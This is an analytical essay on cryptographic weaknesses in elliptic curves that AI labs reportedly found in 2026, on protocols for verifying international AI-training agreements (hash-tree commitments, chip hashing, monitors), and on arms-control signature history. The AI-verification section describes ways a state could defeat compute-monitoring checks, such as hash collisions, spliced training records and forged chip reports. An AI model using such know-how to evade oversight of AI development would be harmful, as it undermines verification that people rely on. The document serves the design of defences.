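Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance of 2 December lists algorithms for operators to find and remove, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. For systems that can't be upgraded yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap, including RSA with 3,072-bit keys and 384-bit elliptic curves but not 256-bit ones. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, inferred from the choice of algorithms that someone might have found an attack on 256-bit curves that doesn't need a quantum computer.

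The security expert Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, adding that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. On 7 December the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the weakness concerned elliptic curves. It said Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI largely reproduced the finding in November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises the story and calls it a rumour from a credible outlet.

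The argument from the guidance is weaker than it looks. The NSA's 2015 list of acceptable older algorithms already left out P-256, so the agency could have published the same advice without any discovery about curves. The guidance also doesn't say that the algorithms on the removal list are broken. Commentators have been reading each other, so five blog posts that agree are not independent evidence. Prince told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, which may have been caution or a sign that the problem is wider. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought that people were reading too much into the advisories. Experts quoted on 3 December in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they spoke before the two companies confirmed their findings.

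Elliptic curves are still the most likely answer, mainly because of reports from people who claim inside knowledge. The number of steps the attack takes matters more, but nobody has published it. The best general method needs about 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit curve. Nobody could carry out an attack of 2¹¹⁰ steps, but a rich state with a few targets in mind might be able to afford one of 2⁸⁰. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) suspects that P-256 falls well short of 128 bits of security, but on how far short it says "No idea".

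### What it would mean for SM2 and the Russian scheme

Anyone who can compute a signer's secret key from the public key can sign anything in the signer's name, and none of SM2's small differences from ECDSA would prevent this.

SM2's recommended curve closely resembles P-256, so an attack on 256-bit curves in general would almost certainly work on it. An attacker could also read previously recorded traffic that was encrypted with SM2. SM9, whose curve is the same size, would probably be no safer.

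The Russian signature standard, GOST R 34.10-2012, allows curves of about 256 or 512 bits. The 256-bit curves would be as vulnerable as SM2, while the best published attack on the 512-bit curves takes around 2²⁵⁶ steps. Since the NSA still accepts 384-bit curves as a stopgap, the new attack may be much less effective against bigger curves. If so, Russia could switch to the larger size already in its standard, while China would have to specify a new curve or speed up NGCC. An attack that relied on a property specific to P-256 might not work against either country's curves, but outsiders have no way to find out.

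SM3, SM4, Streebog and Kuznyechik don't use elliptic curves, so a weakness in the curves would not affect them.

Designing its own curve protects China or Russia against a trapdoor in an American one. But both countries' signature standards rely on the same mathematical problem as the American standard, so a general solution to that problem would work against all three. A national standard protects against a rival who has secretly found such a solution only if it relies on a different problem.

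In China, the only public reaction so far seems to be about the lattice papers. According to a summary by 格隆汇, state television told viewers on 4 December that existing systems were still secure and nobody needed to panic. It also recommended using AI to look for faults in the NGCC candidates. The summary does not mention the American warning of two days earlier. Chinese officials may well know more than the broadcast suggests, and a government that thought its signatures were in danger would have reason not to say so. That would also apply to Russia, which seems to have made no official response by 7 December.

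### Did the NSA already know?

If the weaknesses have always existed, Anthropic may not have been the first to find them. The NSA claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States. Soghoian notes that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, so outsiders know very little about what those mathematicians have achieved.

The blogger Andy Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has known of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves for over a decade. He builds his case on the agency's behaviour:

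- In 2015 it dropped P-256 from its approved list and kept P-384, which offers 192 bits of security. It was content with 128 bits from RSA and from the older kind of discrete-logarithm system, which doesn't use curves.
- In the same year it advised suppliers that had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so, and to wait for post-quantum algorithms.
- It later opposed hybrid schemes, which combine a lattice algorithm with an elliptic curve so that the curve still protects the data if the lattice fails. If the NSA knew that the curve was weak, it would have seen little point in adding one.

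Wang also asks how the NSA could be sure that a surprise attack only a few weeks old would not soon extend to 384-bit curves. He says Alfred Menezes, a leading authority on elliptic curves, has the same suspicion.

All of this has more ordinary explanations. The list before 2015 had two tiers, with P-256 protecting information up to the secret grade and P-384 protecting top-secret information. The 2015 list had one tier for everything, so it kept the larger curve. The NSA said it brought RSA back because older equipment would stay in use longer than it had expected. It attributed its advice to suppliers to progress in quantum computing, which does threaten elliptic curves, and a company facing two expensive replacements would prefer to make only one. The NSA objected that hybrids are complicated and less efficient. Wang finds this unconvincing, and he may be right, but standards bodies do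 argue about such things in good faith. The agency may not be confident in the 384-bit curves at all, since it is telling everyone to stop using them as soon as possible.

Whitehouse's remark that the discovery is new counts a little against the theory. But his centre is part of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, and an official there could hardly have said that its American partner, the NSA, had known for years. The evidence is consistent with the NSA having known or not, and a foreign government has to plan for both possibilities.

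### The case for secrecy

If the attack is practical, publishing it now would let any competent criminal group read traffic or forge signatures years before the affected algorithms are replaced. An American executive order of June 2026 gives agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to replace the signatures there, and until 2035 to finish the migration. Most other countries are no further ahead. Keeping the attack secret during the migration also protects Chinese and Russian users from everyone except the few who know the method.

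A state gains less by keeping its method of breaking a cipher secret if it has already recorded the data it wants to read. New algorithms can't protect that data, whether the method becomes public next year or in ten years. Signatures are easier to protect because their users can stop trusting the old keys before a forger has the resources for the attack.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the assurances that the threat is not immediate and that the post-quantum standards share none of the weaknesses. The first assurance comes from the agency that would gain most if foreigners relaxed, and a Chinese official might suspect that the second is meant to steer the world towards algorithms that the NSA can break. One reply is that the NSA is moving America's own classified networks to the same standards. But Russia made the same argument for Kuznyechik at ISO, and Dual_EC_DRBG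 is an equally good counterexample to both. Anthropic published its lattice attack, which is slightly better evidence of good faith because the company could have withheld that too.

Soghoian also says that people who don't know what is broken may rush to replace everything, and that hasty changes to networks can take important systems down. As he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and academic cryptographers have said little. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST as the official voice instead of the NSA.

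Washington could also name the affected algorithms and roughly estimate the resources the attack requires, without describing how it works. Naming the algorithms would show attackers where to look, which was a good reason for silence in October, but the press has since revealed that. If other governments believed the estimate, it would be very useful to them, because they could judge whether they have two years or ten.

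### How long can such a lead last?

The NSA and IBM kept differential cryptanalysis to themselves for about 15 years. If the New York Times's dates are right, Anthropic had its discovery to itself for about a month. Mathematical secrets may be much harder to keep now that several laboratories have models that can find them. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves say that "American labs are not the only research labs".

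It isn't clear how independent the second discovery was. The companies say they found the weaknesses separately, while the newspaper's sources say that OpenAI largely reproduced Anthropic's result. If OpenAI knew there was something to find in elliptic curves, its search was easier than Anthropic's, and the month between the discoveries is weak evidence of how soon someone would have found the attack without a hint. But now that everyone has the hint, a Chinese laboratory can use its best model to look for attacks on discrete logarithms with good reason to expect a result, a reason nobody had a year ago.

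Wang guesses that a Chinese model will find the same attack within months to a year. That's plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. Chinese models have found dozens of flaws in the NGCC candidates, but many of those candidates were new and barely tested. Finding a better attack on a problem that mathematicians have studied for 40 years is much harder.

American policy could lengthen the gap or shorten it. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, says the NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research. According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, researchers might need security clearances, and the agency might see their findings before others do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused this work. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had earlier told staff to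 stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to The Information, as quoted by int08h. Industry representatives and independent experts told Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, that controls would hurt national security. They have a point, since a pause at American companies does not slow laboratories in China or Russia. But foreign governments would also have reason to fear the NSA's early access, because it would give the agency a head start on every later discovery at those companies.

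When a second state rediscovers a secret attack, the gap in knowledge between the two states shrinks more than their uncertainty about each other. If Chinese researchers found an attack on 256-bit curves tomorrow, they would probably report it to their own government and not publish it, as the Americans did. Each side would then have an attack without knowing that the other had one too. The Chinese also could not tell whether their attack was the same as the American one or much slower, for example taking 2¹⁰⁰ steps when the American one took only 2⁷⁵.

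The restrictions would also make public cryptanalysis less informative. Until now, if an algorithm survived years of attacks by the best researchers, that was fairly good evidence to other governments that it was sound. If the strongest models are in a few American and Chinese laboratories, which need permission to publish attacks, a lack of published attacks may only mean that nobody has received permission.

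## What would AI verification need from cryptography?

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any AI model above a certain size unless it passes safety tests that both have approved. Each would want to check on the other, but neither would let foreign inspectors copy its models or data. The inspected state is the one that has to show its compliance, and the inspecting state is the one that checks it. Each country would be both.

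The limit would probably be a maximum number of computing operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses such a threshold as a stand-in, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to define dangerous training directly.

### Catching one chip is enough

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the design that the main later reports draw on. It has three parts:

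1. At random moments, software inside each AI chip pauses the chip and hashes the part of the model in its memory. These are the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. The chip either stores the hash or signs it and sends it to a server.
2. The developer keeps a training record with the settings, the data in the order of use, and regular copies of the weights, called checkpoints. It gives the inspectors hashes of all this.
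3. Governments track chips from the factory to the owner, so that inspectors can pick some at random and examine them.

The inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, and a run of about 10²⁶ operations occupies 4,030 of them for a year. If each chip records a hash every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the chips in the run will have at least one after a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.8 per cent chance (0.95 × 4,030/100,000) of holding evidence of the run, and examining 60 chips over the year gives a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Finding a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among 10 million chips worldwide would take about 232,000 examinations a year. Shavit thinks about 232 inspectors could do this.

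Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four questions. Did the state describe its computing accurately? Did that computing follow the rules? Did its known data centres do anything else? Does it have any hidden data centres? Cryptography helps mainly with the first three. Inspectors get no records from a hidden data centre, so they have to look for it by other means, such as chip tracking, satellite images and whistleblowers.

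None of this is ready for use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after a few years of serious work.

### A training record in a hash tree

The inspected state needs a way to fix its training record now and reveal small parts of it later, which a commitment provides. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) writes it as Commit(m; ρ), where m is the hidden data and ρ is a fresh random value. The commitment must be binding, so that nobody can open it to two different contents, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about m on its own.

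For a large record, the state can use a hash tree. With four pieces, numbered 0 to 3, it works like this (the sign ‖ means joining two values end to end):

1. The state joins each piece to its number and a fresh random value, and hashes the result. This gives h₀, h₁, h₂ and h₃.
2. It hashes these in pairs to get a = H(h₀ ‖ h₁) and b = H(h₂ ‖ h₃), and then computes the root, H(a ‖ b).
3. It hands over the root and nothing else.
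4. Later, the inspectors ask for piece 2. The state supplies the piece, its random value, h₃ and a. The inspectors compute h₂, then b, then the root, and compare this with the root they received.

*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking AI training, also hashes each piece with its number, which stops anyone from rearranging the pieces afterwards. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a similar tree for warhead data.

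A real record might have 2²⁰ pieces (about a million) of one gigabyte each. With a 256-bit hash function, the root is still only 32 bytes, so a diplomat could carry it on a slip of paper. To open a piece, the state supplies it with 20 neighbouring hashes and one random value, which total 672 bytes. Opening 300 pieces takes 300 gigabytes of data and about 200 kilobytes of hashes and random values.

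The inspectors can check those 300 gigabytes without seeing them. In Shavit's design, the state loads the data into a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster checks the hashes, repeats a few stretches of the training, and outputs only whether the record passed.

If a share p of the pieces is false and the inspectors open n pieces at random, the chance that they open at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

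| False pieces | 30 opened | 300 opened | 3,000 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| one piece in 2²⁰ | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Except in the last row, these chances hardly depend on the size of the record, so inspectors need about as many openings to check a petabyte as to check a terabyte.

A commitment lets inspectors detect changes the state made to the record after handing over the root, because the hashes won't match when they open an altered piece. If the state wrote something false into the record before then, the hashes still match, and the inspectors have to repeat the computation to find the error.

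The last row of the table matters because even a very small lie can be useful to a state that wants to cheat. Baker and colleagues describe how a state could join the records of two different training runs. Every step would be real except the one at the join, which random sampling would almost certainly miss. They recommend running tests that take little compute on every step, such as checking for sudden changes in the weights.

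Repeating a computation can also give slightly different results when chips add the same numbers in a different order, because of rounding. Even the slightest difference changes a hash completely, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes only to check the stored data. The recomputed weights just have to be close enough to the recorded ones.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) introduces a fingerprint for weights that lets a checker match a later checkpoint to it geometrically. This could be convenient, but a fingerprint that shows how close two models are presumably also reveals something about them. Harack and colleagues suggest fingerprinting a finished model with an ordinary hash, which doesn't show how close two models are, so a developer who slightly changed a single weight would get a new fingerprint for practically the same model.

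### Two histories, or a leak

A state that can find collisions can prepare two versions of a piece of training data with the same hash. It can then hand over one root and later show inspectors either version. If they are searching for weapons research, for example, it could show them a version that contains none, as long as they don't also repeat the training on that piece.

To cheat with a collision, the state has to prepare both versions of a record before it hands over the root. Afterwards, it needs a second input that matches a fingerprint it has already given away, which is far harder to find than a collision. A collision attack discovered in ten years therefore won't help a state rewrite today's records, but one that the inspected state secretly knows today is much more dangerous.

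Weak hiding benefits the inspecting state instead. Without the random values, inspectors could learn a lot from hashes by guessing what had been hashed. If a piece contained only a training setting with 1,000 plausible values, they could hash all 1,000 and see which one matched. Every opening would also give them the hashes of neighbouring pieces, whose contents they could try to guess in the same way. A 256-bit random value makes such guessing hopeless, even with a large quantum computer.

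The inspected state can produce these random values with its own generator, so it doesn't need to trust anyone else's. But if that generator is predictable, like Dual_EC_DRBG, the inspecting state could start guessing again.

Harack and colleagues propose using several hash functions in parallel for extra assurance, a simple form of combiner. They warn against older functions because a flaw in one could in theory let the inspecting state learn something from the commitments. The inspecting state keeps every root and neighbouring hash it receives, so the commitments must hide the data for as long as the data are sensitive.

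### Choosing what to open

In Shavit's design, the inspecting state picks the chips. This protects it against a rigged sample, but the inspected state may wonder why the "random" choices keep falling on its most sensitive laboratories. The two sides can avoid this quarrel by choosing together, using a standard method that needs only a hash function:

1. After the inspected state has handed over its root, each side picks a random 256-bit number and sends the other its hash.
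2. When both hashes have arrived, both sides reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
3. They combine the two numbers by exclusive-or and use the result to generate the list of pieces.

The list is random if either side chose its number honestly. A side that could find collisions could prepare two numbers with the same hash and, after seeing the other side's number, reveal the one that gave the better list. A side that could reverse the hash function could learn the other's number early and choose its own accordingly. The hash function only has to resist these attacks for a few minutes. A side could also refuse to reveal its number when it doesn't like the result, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a violation.

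A badly designed sampling method can be manipulated even if its hash function is perfect. Baker and colleagues consider letting a developer store only the usage data items whose hashes fall within a certain range. The developer could bias this seemingly random sample by making tiny changes to an item until its hash fell inside or outside the range. If the range covered one hash in 100, it would take about 100 tries to get a harmless item into the sample, and usually one or two to keep an incriminating item out.

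### Reports from chips and monitors

A chip that reports over a network has to prove that the report is its own. Baker and colleagues want chips to sign certificates that record which code and data produced a given model. Inspectors would include a fresh number, called a nonce, in each request so that the inspected state couldn't reuse an old report. The chip would also count its certificates so that inspectors could tell if any were missing.

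Someone who can forge these signatures can report that a busy chip was idle. Such a forgery mainly helps the inspected state, but the inspecting state could also forge a report to invent a violation. Elliptic-curve signatures are a particular worry because the undisclosed weaknesses of 2026 may affect them.

Once both sides have a report on file, a later forgery does less damage. If they put each day's reports into a hash tree and exchanged the roots, someone who broke the signature scheme a year later couldn't backdate a forged report to one of those days.

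Signatures on the chip's own software have to last longer. A chip normally accepts only software that its designer has signed, and in an agreement between rivals at least one side will distrust the designer. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the designer's keys and giving a chosen verifier the authority to approve software, but the other side might then distrust the verifier. They also note that manufacturers often burn a chip's startup software into permanent memory. If that software relied on a signature scheme that later failed, the owner might have to replace the chip. In their example of a serious hardware flaw, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

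Some proposals would also use signatures to control whether chips can run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes chips that slow down or stop when a signed licence expires. With a forged licence, the inspected state could continue a forbidden run, while a regulator could disable a rival's data centres by withholding a real one. Having several parties approve each run would reduce this danger, but nobody has built a prototype. It is also unclear who would keep the keys, or what should happen when one party doesn't respond.

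Verification is possible without signed reports, but less convenient. Shavit's chips can keep their hashes in memory that only the chip's own software can write to, until an inspector comes to read them. Inspectors would have to visit anyway to check for tampering, because an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its security features, but is unlikely to do so without leaving marks.

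*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a monitor on the cable between a data centre and the outside world. The monitor records the traffic so that it can be checked later, and the chips don't need to be changed.

### Secret channels and hidden proofs

If monitors send data to inspectors over a network, they need to encrypt it. The two ends would normally use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, and then a block cipher to encrypt the data. The encryption may have to last for decades, because an eavesdropper can store the traffic and decrypt it later. Model weights probably lose much of their value within a few years, but Baker and colleagues point out that the stored data can include medical records or classified intelligence.

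The inspecting state or a third country outside the agreement could benefit from a broken channel. The best defence is to send very little. The jointly trusted cluster only needs to report "passed" or "failed", and inspectors can read a monitor's log on site while the other side watches.

Encryption can also hinder inspectors. A monitor inside a data centre can't read encrypted traffic between chips unless the state shares the keys. The volume of traffic is a problem too, since a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second fills a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues therefore expect such monitors to keep only random samples or to analyse the data as they arrive.

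Zero-knowledge proofs could, in principle, replace much of this. They let a checker confirm that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* gives the example of an insurance company whose private model has passed an audit. The company publishes a commitment to the model and proves to each customer that their answer came from that model, so it can't switch models after the audit.

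A proof system has to be sound, which means that nobody can prove a false statement. Otherwise, the inspected state could "prove" that it kept to the limit when it didn't. The proofs also must not reveal the inspected state's secrets to the inspecting state.

In 2023, Shavit thought these methods could handle small tasks, such as proving how far apart two hidden checkpoints are, but judged them far too slow for long stretches of training on models with billions of weights. His design therefore relies on a jointly trusted cluster, so the two states must trust the hardware and the guards as well as the mathematics.

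### Who gains when something fails

| Job | What must hold | Who gains if it fails | How long it must hold | Public-key cryptography? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to records or weights | no collisions | inspected state, which can show two histories | until it hands over the root | no |
| Committing to records or weights | no second input for a given hash | inspected state, which can rewrite the record | until the last opening | no |
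| Committing to records or weights | hiding | inspecting state, which can read secrets | decades | no |
| Choosing pieces together | binding and hiding | whichever side can steer the choice | minutes | no |
| Reports from chips and monitors | no forged signatures | inspected state, which can fake a report; sometimes the inspecting state | until both sides have filed the report | usually |
| Approving chip software or licences | no forged signatures | inspected state, which can evade the controls | the life of the chip | usually |
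| Sending confidential data | secrecy | inspecting state or an outsider | decades | usually, to agree on a key |
| Proving facts about a computation | no false proofs | inspected state, which can hide a violation | until the checker accepts the proof | depends on the method |
| Proving facts about a computation | no leaks | inspecting state | decades | depends on the method |

A state can commit to a record, choose with its rival which parts to open, and open them using only a hash function and some random numbers. The two states don't have to agree on an elliptic curve, exchange keys or trust a certificate authority. Some checks don't involve secrets. For instance, if a monitor's software is public, an inspector who can read the device's memory directly can hash the contents and compare the result with the hash of the published version.

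### Which algorithms do the proposals name?

The proposals give little detail about which algorithms to use. Shavit asks for a "publicly-agreed cryptographic hash function" but doesn't name one. Harack and colleagues name no algorithm in their section on cryptography, although they expect post-quantum replacements to add little to the cost. Baker and colleagues outline how chips would sign certificates without specifying a signature scheme. This is reasonable in a general design, since any sound hash function will do for a hash tree. But American and Chinese negotiators would have to pick one, and these passages don't discuss whose standards to use.

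The choice of hardware could determine which algorithms the two sides use. Shavit and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* both recommend open-source security modules, naming OpenTitan, a Google project, and Caliptra, which Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to build into their chips. Chinese engineers could read these designs line by line, but the algorithms in them would presumably still be the ones that American companies use. Huawei has announced its own security features for AI chips, so the two sides' chips might well come with different national algorithms. Baker and colleagues suggest an international contest to find flaws in verification technology, and give NIST as an example of an organiser, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept NIST as neutral.

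Harack and colleagues argued in 2025 that cryptographic evidence can be at least as reliable as physical evidence, because the whole internet depends on cryptography and it has held up. Since the American warning of December 2026, this argument has been less convincing for elliptic-curve signatures and key exchange, but it is still good for hash functions.

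## Have rival states shared cryptography for arms control before?

The clearest example of rival states sharing cryptography is the global network of stations that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs to detect nuclear explosions. Russia, China and the United States all host stations, which digitally sign their data. Cold War treaties tended to restrict cryptography instead. SALT II, the 1979 agreement on strategic weapons, banned encrypting missile-test data where this would hamper verification.

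Much of the theory behind signed monitoring data came from Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. He called the two sides the host and the monitor, which in an AI agreement would be the inspected state and the inspecting state.

### Data the host can read but not forge

In the early 1970s Sandia was designing seismic stations that would stand on Soviet soil and detect underground nuclear tests. According to Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, the Americans had to know that the data were genuine, and the Soviets had to be able to read everything the stations sent, because otherwise the stations could transmit information that the treaty didn't cover. Diffie's *Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* gives the example of instruments that measure details of a weapon's design as well as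 the size of the explosion.

The American military normally authenticated a message by adding a secret suffix and encrypting both. A receiver who decrypted the result and found the right suffix knew the message was genuine. But the Soviets would not have accepted messages they couldn't read.

A station could also send its data in readable form and add a short code computed from the data and a secret key. But anyone who can check such a code can also produce one, so if the Soviets had the key in advance, they could forge data. If they didn't, the code would look like random bits to them, and they couldn't tell whether it contained a hidden message.

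In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found a compromise:

1. The station sends readable data with a code that depends on all of it.
2. The Americans check the code with their copy of the key.
3. They then give the Soviets that key, and the station moves on to a new one.
4. The Soviets recompute the code. If it matches, they can be confident that it contained nothing else.

To hide a message in the code, the Americans would have had to find a key that turned the given data into a code of their choosing. The Soviets would have had to solve essentially the same problem to forge data, so both sides relied on the strength of the same cipher. However, the Soviets could only look for hidden messages after the data had left the country. Changing keys more often shortened this delay but could not remove it.

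Public-key signatures solved this problem, because the key that checks a signature can't produce one. The Americans would put a signing device in the borehole with the seismic sensors, and the device would destroy its secret key if anyone tampered with it. The Soviets would get the checking key and could hold each message briefly to check it before releasing it. Each message would include the station's number, the time and a serial number, which would expose any replay of old data. Diffie adds that the Soviets could compare the readings with those from a nearby station of their own.

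In 1979 Sandia announced a circuit board that computed RSA signatures using 256-bit numbers, which are about 77 digits long. According to Diffie, factoring a 39-digit number was a landmark in 1975, but by 1988 researchers could factor numbers twice that long in hours on a Cray-1 supercomputer. Anyone with such a machine could then have forged the board's signatures.

### Proof for third parties

The Americans would still have known their own signing key, so they could have forged evidence of a Soviet test. This wouldn't have mattered if they only wanted to convince themselves. But if they had taken their evidence to the United Nations, the Soviets could have said it was fake.

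Simmons and his colleagues considered combining secret numbers from all the parties into one key, but the parties would have had to trust the equipment that used it. They chose instead a chain in which the monitor, the host and an arbiter would each build a signing device, and the data would pass through all three. No party could forge the complete chain of signatures alone. If the host published its own key to disown an embarrassing record, the other two signatures would still authenticate the record.

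The devices could have used different algorithms, one American and one Soviet. This was an early answer to the problem of choosing cryptography for rivals. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, concluded that each participant needed to trust only the part they had contributed.

| Method | Can the host read the data? | When can the host check for hidden messages? | Who can forge data without breaking a cipher? |
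|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting everything | no | only with the key | the monitor |
| Compromise of 1972 | yes | after transmission | the monitor |
| One public-key signature | yes | before transmission | the monitor |
| Chain of signatures | yes | before transmission | nobody alone |

Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that a cheat would interfere only with the data. A signature shows which device produced the data, but not that the device was measuring the right thing.

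### Hidden messages in signatures

Simmons also found a gap in the host's check. If a message has two valid signatures, the station can use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. Both pass the host's check, and only someone who knows the secret can tell them apart. He named this the subliminal channel. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), he notes that detecting it can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

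In his first version, hiding information weakened the protection against forgery. Suppose a valid message is a 48-bit number followed by 16 zeros, and the station encrypts it as a 64-bit block. A block chosen at random will decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros about once in 65,536 tries. If every message has two valid encrypted forms, twice as many blocks are valid, and a forger will succeed about once in 32,768 tries.

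Many signature schemes can carry hidden information without this drawback. ECDSA, SM2 and the Russian scheme, for example, use a fresh random number for each signature, so a single message has an enormous number of valid signatures. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) says that a signature made with one of the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits.

Simmons discovered the channel in 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviets count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were occupied. The Americans were the host in this case, so the Soviets needed signatures that the Americans couldn't forge, and the Americans had to worry about messages hidden in those signatures. If the signing device leaked just ten bits, it would give away the location of a missile, because ten bits are enough to identify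 one silo in 1,000.

According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the NSA thought the method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The blog's only source is Simmons's own account, written nearly two decades later. The work was classified at first. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) says that Simmons interested academics in the problem by presenting it in 1983 as a puzzle about two prisoners who must plan an escape through messages their warden reads.

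The host can close the channel by requiring a scheme in which every message has exactly one valid signature. Cryptographers have also designed schemes that provably prevent hidden messages.

### How the test-ban stations sign their data

The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996, and more than 180 states have signed it. It provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive particles and gases. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key methods for a system with so many members, because with a shared key, any state able to check the data could also forge them.

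In 1999 the CTBTO adopted the American Digital Signature Standard (DSS), whose signature algorithm came from the NSA. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how an unnamed international organisation, almost certainly the CTBTO, introduced it. Their first idea was to split signing keys among several parties, so that a minimum number of them would have to cooperate to sign. But nobody had a practical way to do this with DSS, and researchers had found flaws in some of the existing methods. The organisation used administrative rules instead:

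1. A team at the station generates a key pair. The secret key stays in the station's hardware. According to Güralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual*, which describes one manufacturer's equipment, nobody can ever retrieve it.
2. Observers at the station sign messages containing the public key and send them to a key management centre.
3. A minimum number of authorised people at the centre check these messages and approve a certificate, which links the public key to the station.
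4. The station signs its data. The central data centre and the member states' own centres can check the signatures.

Under Simmons's plan, the monitor would have controlled the secret key, whereas in the CTBTO's system no state is supposed to have a copy. Member states do help run the system, however. They could nominate experts for the CTBTO's April 2026 course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, which taught station operators to generate keys and request certificates.

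The procedure has taken a lot of work. At least six contractors helped specify the system, and Crawford and Chadwick found it hard to explain public-key cryptography to staff and users. Even users who understood the system disliked the burden. Crawford and Chadwick conclude that trust came mainly from the number of people, countries and stations involved, all of which the organisation had before it introduced signatures.

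Russia and the United States each host more than 30 of the planned facilities, and China hosts about a dozen. All three can check data from the others' stations. But the United States and China have never ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty isn't in force, so no state has had to rely on these signatures in a formal dispute under it.

The host can also stop sending data. In August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting in the days after a deadly explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa. The signatures prevented anyone from filling the gap with forged data, but they couldn't show what the stations would have measured.

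Replacing the algorithm has been slow. *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, a 2019 poster by Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, explains that DSS in its original form relied on the hash function SHA-1 and keys of at most 1,024 bits, neither of which was still secure enough. The CTBTO's staff had proposed a gradual move to ECDSA, and by 2018 they had tested it at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. They also needed new hardware, because the maker of their preferred signing device had stopped producing it. The replacement cost 56 euros, while the old one cost more than 1,000. If the stations now use 256-bit curves, the undisclosed weaknesses of 2026 may force them to switch again.

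### Did any state object to the algorithm?

The recorded objections are to RSA. Crawford and Chadwick report that several member states preferred DSS because many governments worried about the spread of encryption technology. RSA can encrypt messages as well as sign them, while DSS, at least in principle, can only sign. The organisation therefore ruled out algorithms that weren't based on DSS.

There seems to be no public record of Russia, China or anyone else objecting to DSS because it was American. This is a little surprising, given the opposition that the NSA's later designs met at ISO. One explanation is that the CTBTO chose DSS seven years before NIST adopted Dual_EC_DRBG and 14 years before the Snowden leaks.

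The stakes were also lower than they would be for encryption. The measurements aren't secret, so a trapdoor in DSS wouldn't have exposed them. It could have let the NSA forge data from a Russian station, but the vibrations from a real explosion reach stations in many countries, including stations Russia runs for its own purposes. *Putting the CTBT into practice* points out that one type of station can also make up for gaps in another. For example, the Arctic has few underwater listening stations, but seismic stations there can pick up signals that pass from the sea into the land. A forger would have to produce matching data for all the other stations that should have detected the explosion.

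### Declarations in escrow

In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten, then all at Princeton University, proposed a cryptographic escrow for nuclear declarations. Their example was North Korea, which might refuse to hand over a full list of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations because an enemy could use it as a list of targets. The escrow would let it declare everything at once but reveal the contents in stages:

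1. The state writes a complete declaration of its sites and weapons and hands over a commitment to it.
2. As negotiations make progress, it opens one part of the declaration at a time.
3. Inspectors check that the part matches the commitment, then visit the sites it describes.

The state can't adjust later parts of its declaration to fit what the inspectors find. If satellites detect a secret plant, the state has to show that the plant was in the original declaration or admit that the declaration was incomplete.

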